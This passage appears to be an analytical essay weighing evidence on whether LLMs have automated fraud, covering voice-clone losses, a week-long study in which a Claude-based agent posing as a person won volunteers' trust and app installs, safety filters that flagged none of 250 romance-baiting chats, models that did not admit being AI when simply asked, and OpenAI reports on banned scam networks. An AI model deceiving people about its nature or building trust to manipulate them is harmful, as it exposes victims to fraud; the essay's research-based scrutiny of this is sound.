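The largest case he has posted about, in November 2026, involves three men whom US prosecutors accuse of using AI to imitate the voices and images of executives and lawyers. The men allegedly stole more than $129 million from companies around the world between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a video call in which, according to Trend Micro, every other participant was fake. Criminals can justify a lot of preparation to deceive an employee who handles large payments, so these frauds would probably make sense even if cloning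 were expensive.

### How much money cloned voices take

The best official figures for the United States are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Victims reported losing just over $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble. That figure covers only distress scams, although Trend Micro repeats it as the total for AI voice phishing. The FBI separately counts business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a boss or supplier to redirect a payment. Companies lost over $30 million to such cases involving AI, some of which used cloned voices and others only text.

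Both sums are small compared with the $893 million in total losses that the FBI links to AI. Investment scams account for $632 million of that. The FBI says scammers in these schemes use AI both to hold thousands of differently worded conversations and to fake celebrity endorsements, so not all of the $632 million was lost to the kind of scam that Schneier and Raghavan described. Still, the family emergency calls that get so much press make up well under 1% of AI-related losses.

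These numbers depend on what victims noticed and chose to report, and the FBI thinks that many victims of investment scams don't realise AI was involved. The $129 million case also suggests that the business figure is too low, though its victims were spread over several countries and about two years. On the other hand, some calls reported as voice clones may not have been. Scammers were phoning grandparents and pretending to be relatives in tears long before voice cloning existed, and a frightened person can mistake a stranger's voice for a relative's. Jennifer DeStefano, whose case Cloudwards describes, told the US Senate that the sobs she heard on the phone were unmistakably her daughter's, but her daughter was asleep at a ski lodge. DeStefano's certainty shows how convincing such a call can be, but it doesn't establish whether the voice was cloned.

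Trend Micro says most people can't tell a cloned voice from a real one, but it cites no study. A listening test in a quiet room would probably overstate how well people can tell the difference when they think their child is in danger.

### Calling back

The standard advice is to hang up and call the relative on a number you already have. This works because the scammer usually doesn't control the relative's own phone. Trend Micro warns against checking through the social media account that the message came from, because criminals sometimes hijack an account, copy the owner's voice from its videos, and answer the call-back themselves. JPMorgan Chase's *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* also tells staff and customers to confirm unusual requests through a separate, trusted channel.

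Families can also agree on a secret word. A scammer who has cloned a relative's voice would still have to guess it. The word doesn't help if a hacker can read it in the family's messages, or if a terrified parent forgets to ask for it.

Neither Trend Micro nor JPMorgan Chase cites a trial of these measures, so the case for them rests on reasoning and individual stories. The reasoning for call-backs is good if the victim chooses whom to call. In the $129 million fraud, the fake executive allegedly told employees to contact a lawyer at a well-known firm, and the lawyer was also one of the fraudsters.

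## Automating the long conversation

A scammer with a cloned voice exploits the trust a victim already has in someone else, but a romance-baiting scammer has to build trust as a stranger. Schneier and Raghavan's central claim was that an LLM could do this with many victims at once. Gressel and colleagues tested whether an LLM can win a stranger's trust over a week, in what they describe as the first controlled study of its kind. They also asked scam workers how they use LLMs now. The LLM did very well in the trial, but the workers described a much less automated process.

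### A week of texting

Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers through a university for what they called a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer had two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, texting each one for at least 15 minutes a day. One partner was a person, and the other was an LLM agent, a program that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to play an invented character. The volunteers did not know that either partner was software. Both partners worked from a seven-day plan based on scam playbooks and victims' chats, but kept the friendship platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fake investment platform.

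The 22 people who finished the week gave the agent an average trust score of 3.78 out of 5 and the person 3.31, Greenberg (2026) reported in the Wired article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*. If people trusted both partners equally, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007). The agent also got 46% of participants (about ten people) to install its app, compared with 18% (about four) for the person.

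The agent led most clearly on emotional trust, such as whether people felt they could confide in their partner. Its lead on reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise, was small enough that it could be due to chance. A victim presumably needs to trust a scammer in both ways before sending money.

To stay consistent, the agent saved a summary of each day's chat. It still made mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself a second time. People accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today". Real romance-baiting scams often last months, so a week is too short to show whether people would stay so forgiving.

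The human partners were probably weaker than real scammers. They were university staff who had six hours of training and did the texting as part of their regular jobs. Greenberg's article calls the human partner an expert in romance scams, which seems to overstate their expertise. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scam workers have months of practice and, under forced labour, a desperate motive to succeed.

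The agent may also have won by being more attentive, since participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. It never had other work to do, and it restarted the conversation when someone went quiet. This attentiveness would also help a scammer, and it is close to what Schneier and Raghavan meant by scammers that never sleep. But the result doesn't show that an LLM is more persuasive than a person who puts in the same hours.

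The result for the apps is weaker than the result for trust. The person recommended a puzzle game, while the agent recommended a productivity app that it claimed to have written itself. Trying a new friend's own program is a favour, which people may find harder to refuse. The researchers used two different requests to avoid making participants suspicious, but they could have swapped the apps for half the group. They call the difference significant without giving a p-value. By the standard exact test for paired answers, ten installs against four passes the usual 5% threshold only if all four people who installed the person's app also installed the agent's.

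Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest. The rest had to chat every day, whereas a scammer's target can stop replying, and many do within the first few exchanges. Nobody risked any money. The 46% is therefore not an estimate of how many people an LLM could defraud.

According to Greenberg, only one participant realized without being told that a partner was an AI. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight and compare it to victims who see the warning signs only after the scam is over. It could also mean that anyone with a reason to look could have noticed the differences all along. If so, a well-timed warning might help, although a real victim has no second partner for comparison.

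### Friendly chats and safety filters

Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that check messages for harmful content, from OpenAI, Google and Meta, on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations covering the contact and trust-building stages. The filters correctly identified none of them. They raised some alarms, but always over innocent remarks. Meta's filter did flag 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which use threats and urgent demands. A romance-baiting worker spends most of the time asking whether the victim slept well or has eaten lunch, so these conversations contain little of the abuse or obvious fraud that such filters are designed to detect.

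An LLM wrote the test conversations, and experts reviewed 40% of them, so real chats might contain slightly more for the filters to detect. Gressel and colleagues think defenders should instead analyse whole conversations, looking for quick intimacy followed by talk of money.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, told Greenberg that the study did not reflect its current safeguards. It said it now tests every new model on simulated romance scams and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of them. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers whole scams, including the request for an investment, while they are concerned about the friendly part that comes first. In a 2026 retest, Claude Opus 5 admitted to being an AI when someone told it that the deception was unethical, but never when someone just asked. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did not admit it in either case.

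None of these company safeguards would affect the scammer in the 2023 essay, who runs an open model on a laptop. But the trial did not test that setup, because its agent relied on large commercial models, which were far more capable than anything that fitted on a laptop in April 2023.

### What the workers use

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked insiders specifically about AI. All 34 people they interviewed then said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to translate, polish their wording and draft replies from the chat history. "It is all ChatGPT now, I do not speak a single word English," one said. Managers banned Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

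Some operations went further and used LLMs to vary their opening messages, and a few ran pilots in which one worker used an LLM to help answer several victims at once. Of the practices described in the interviews, these pilots come closest to what Schneier and Raghavan predicted, because they let each worker handle more victims. Fewer than 35% of the interviewees described automation of this kind.

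Nobody reported an operation that had fully automated trust-building. In one operation, bots sent the greetings and people took over as soon as a target replied. Senior staff kept control of the extraction stage in every reported operation. Gressel and colleagues call the work of the 87% in the Myanmar division readily automatable, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them LLMs have replaced.

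### The networks OpenAI banned

OpenAI can see what scammers type into ChatGPT, so its reports are a useful check on the interviews. The first case, described in *Romance-baiting scam* (2025), involved accounts that apparently came from Cambodia. The scammers replied to social media posts, often about golf, by men over 40, many of them doctors. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate their chats between Chinese and either Japanese or English, and sometimes asked for a reply in the voice of a flirtatious young woman. Many attempts failed, and some targets told the scammers they recognised the fraud.

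By October 2025, OpenAI had banned more scam networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. It concluded in *Scam operations* (2025) that most of them were adding AI to methods they already used. One group invited people to a WhatsApp chat in which half a dozen supposed investors discussed their trades. The scammers wrote every part themselves and used ChatGPT to translate the whole conversation at once. OpenAI also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them.

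The most automated case is "Date Bait", as OpenAI called it in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A network that very likely operated from Cambodia advertised a fake dating agency to young men in Indonesia. The ads led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram. There, automated replies and people using ChatGPT continued the conversation. A "mentor" then pressed the men to pay for a series of tasks and finally to pay invented fees. OpenAI thinks the network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but OpenAI relied largely on the scammers' own messages and could not confirm their income.

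In Date Bait, criminals used a chatbot on real victims. The operation still fell somewhat short of the essay's forecast, because people remained involved once the men reached Telegram and the network had separate teams for finding leads, receiving them and supervising. OpenAI also thought that the targeted ads did much to attract victims. If so, reaching the right people was still a large part of the work, although Schneier and Raghavan had treated it as the easy part.

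OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another network, probably based around the Cambodian city of Poipet. Its members ran romance, investment and gambling scams and posed as police officers collecting fines. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, invent personas and forge documents. Schneier (2026) quoted the findings on his blog in *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* and called the network's scope "impressive". He did not mention his 2023 forecast or say that the conversations ran without human operators, and OpenAI described people operating the accounts.

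OpenAI sees only its own users, so these reports would miss a gang that had automated its chats with an open model. The 34 interviews are less likely to have missed such a gang, but they ended in 2025.

### Why gangs still use forced labour

One reader of Schneier's post hoped that crime syndicates would switch to LLM agents and stop kidnapping people, a possibility that Schneier and Raghavan had raised in 2023. The Poipet case gives little support for this, because the network was still recruiting people to chat after it had access to an LLM. The accounts that wrote scam messages with ChatGPT also made advertisements for "chatter" jobs in the city that included flights, meals and housing. Other users kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations referred to escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish what had happened to any particular worker.

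Insiders considered trafficked labour cheaper than AI, even though the LLM behind the Chatterbox decoys cost only about $2 a day. The model's price alone can't easily explain their view, but a gang would also have to build the system, keep its accounts from being banned and pay someone to watch for mistakes.

Captive workers bring in money beyond what they earn from scams. Compounds often demand a ransom before they let someone leave, and one worker said his family had paid $40,000. A gang that replaced its workers with software would lose this income. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told Greenberg that gangs may not yet feel forced to automate, since the labour is free and "they also get money for those people as well".

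Gressel and colleagues expect police raids on compounds, along with falling AI prices, to push gangs towards full automation, which they regard as inevitable. Their forecast assumes that governments will keep up the pressure on the compounds. Erin West, a former prosecutor who runs an anti-scam organisation, told Greenberg that investigators currently learn a lot from the compounds because they are so visible. With software, she said, the same work could happen in a "two-bedroom apartment". Fewer people would suffer forced labour, but the police would have much more trouble finding the scammers.

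### The lone scammer

Scam compounds already have workers, so they may be the last to need automated ones. A small operator without staff, like the scammer with a laptop whom Schneier and Raghavan imagined, has more to gain. Two studies of criminal forums offer some evidence about such operators.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched more than 100 million posts for discussions of AI. They found 97,895 relevant threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and read a sample of about 3,200. Forum users were very interested in AI, but it had not disrupted their business or made it much easier for beginners to start. Its main effects were in areas that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search results and running social media bots, and in some romance scams.

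That exception matters because the 2023 essay gives reason to expect an effect on romance scams. Still, Hughes and colleagues found nothing like the wave it predicted. They also argue that criminals often struggle to expand because of tedious work, such as administration and cashing out, which a persuasive chatbot would not do for them.

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, found a similar pattern in nearly 68,000 posts and 305,000 comments from nine communities on Dread, a dark web forum, up to January 2026. Discussion of AI was concentrated in the communities where people share hacking tools, stolen data and fraud techniques. Those devoted to forging documents, attacking banks and laundering money barely discussed it. Most of this activity is card and bank fraud, so the study offers little evidence about long cons, but it supports Herley's point that turning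 deception into cash takes work that software doesn't easily replace.

Forums are an imperfect guide to what criminals do. Someone with a profitable scam bot has good reason not to discuss it, and Hughes and colleagues deliberately left organised crime groups out of their study. Still, the forum evidence suggests that LLMs have not yet turned large numbers of amateurs into successful fraudsters.

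Schneier's posts also address the social side of scams. In *Use of Generative AI in Scams*, posted in October 2025, Schneier (2025) recommended *ScamGPT* by Swartz, Marwick and Larson (2025), a guide to AI-assisted fraud that describes most scams as "deeply mundane". The passage he quoted attributes people's vulnerability partly to circumstances such as travel or insecure work, and calls for social remedies as well as technical ones.

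### Rising losses and the problem of cause

Reported fraud losses in the United States are rising quickly. The FBI's total for internet crime rose from $16.6 billion in 2024 to $20.877 billion in 2025, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects reports of consumer fraud, recorded $12.5 billion in 2024 and $15.9 billion in 2025. The same loss can appear in both totals, so they can't be added together.

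The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in 2025. It received 22,364 of them, out of about a million complaints, and they accounted for the $893 million mentioned earlier, or 4.3% of all losses. For investment scams, the share was 7.3%.

Fraud losses were growing fast before scammers had ChatGPT, so their rise since then doesn't prove that Schneier and Raghavan were right. An FTC official told Congress in March 2026 that reported losses had risen nearly 430% since 2020, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. That implies a total of about $3 billion in 2020. The FTC also said that losses rose 25% in 2024, which puts the 2023 total at about $10 billion. Losses therefore grew by almost 50% a year between 2020 and 2023, and by about 26% a year over the next two years. The average annual increase in dollars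 rose from roughly $2.3 billion to $3 billion. Neither the growth rate nor the dollar increase shows a sharp break when LLMs arrived.

The details of the increase also have several possible explanations. In 2024, the number of fraud reports stayed about the same, but the share of people who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Scammers may have become more persuasive, with or without AI, or people who lost nothing may have stopped bothering to report. According to the testimony quoted by The Daily Hodl (2026), the rise since 2020 came largely from more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. Romance-baiting scams run by human workers were already causing losses that large before 2023.

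Most victims never report their losses. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (Consumer Federation of America, 2026) adjusts for this and estimates the AI-related part at $6.3 billion. The total and the AI-related part are each about seven times the FBI's figures, so the adjustment makes the estimated losses much larger without changing AI's share.

That share also leaves out any AI that victims never noticed. If the FBI could see inside the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, it might label nearly all of the compounds' income as AI-related, since every worker interviewed after late 2024 used ChatGPT. That label still would not show how much of the money the gangs would have stolen without AI.

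To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to compare similar scam teams with and without LLMs, or the same teams before and after adopting them. They would also need data that national totals don't include, such as the number of victims each worker handles and losses from scams in languages the gang's workers don't speak. The number of victims per worker would be especially informative because it should rise if Schneier and Raghavan are right.
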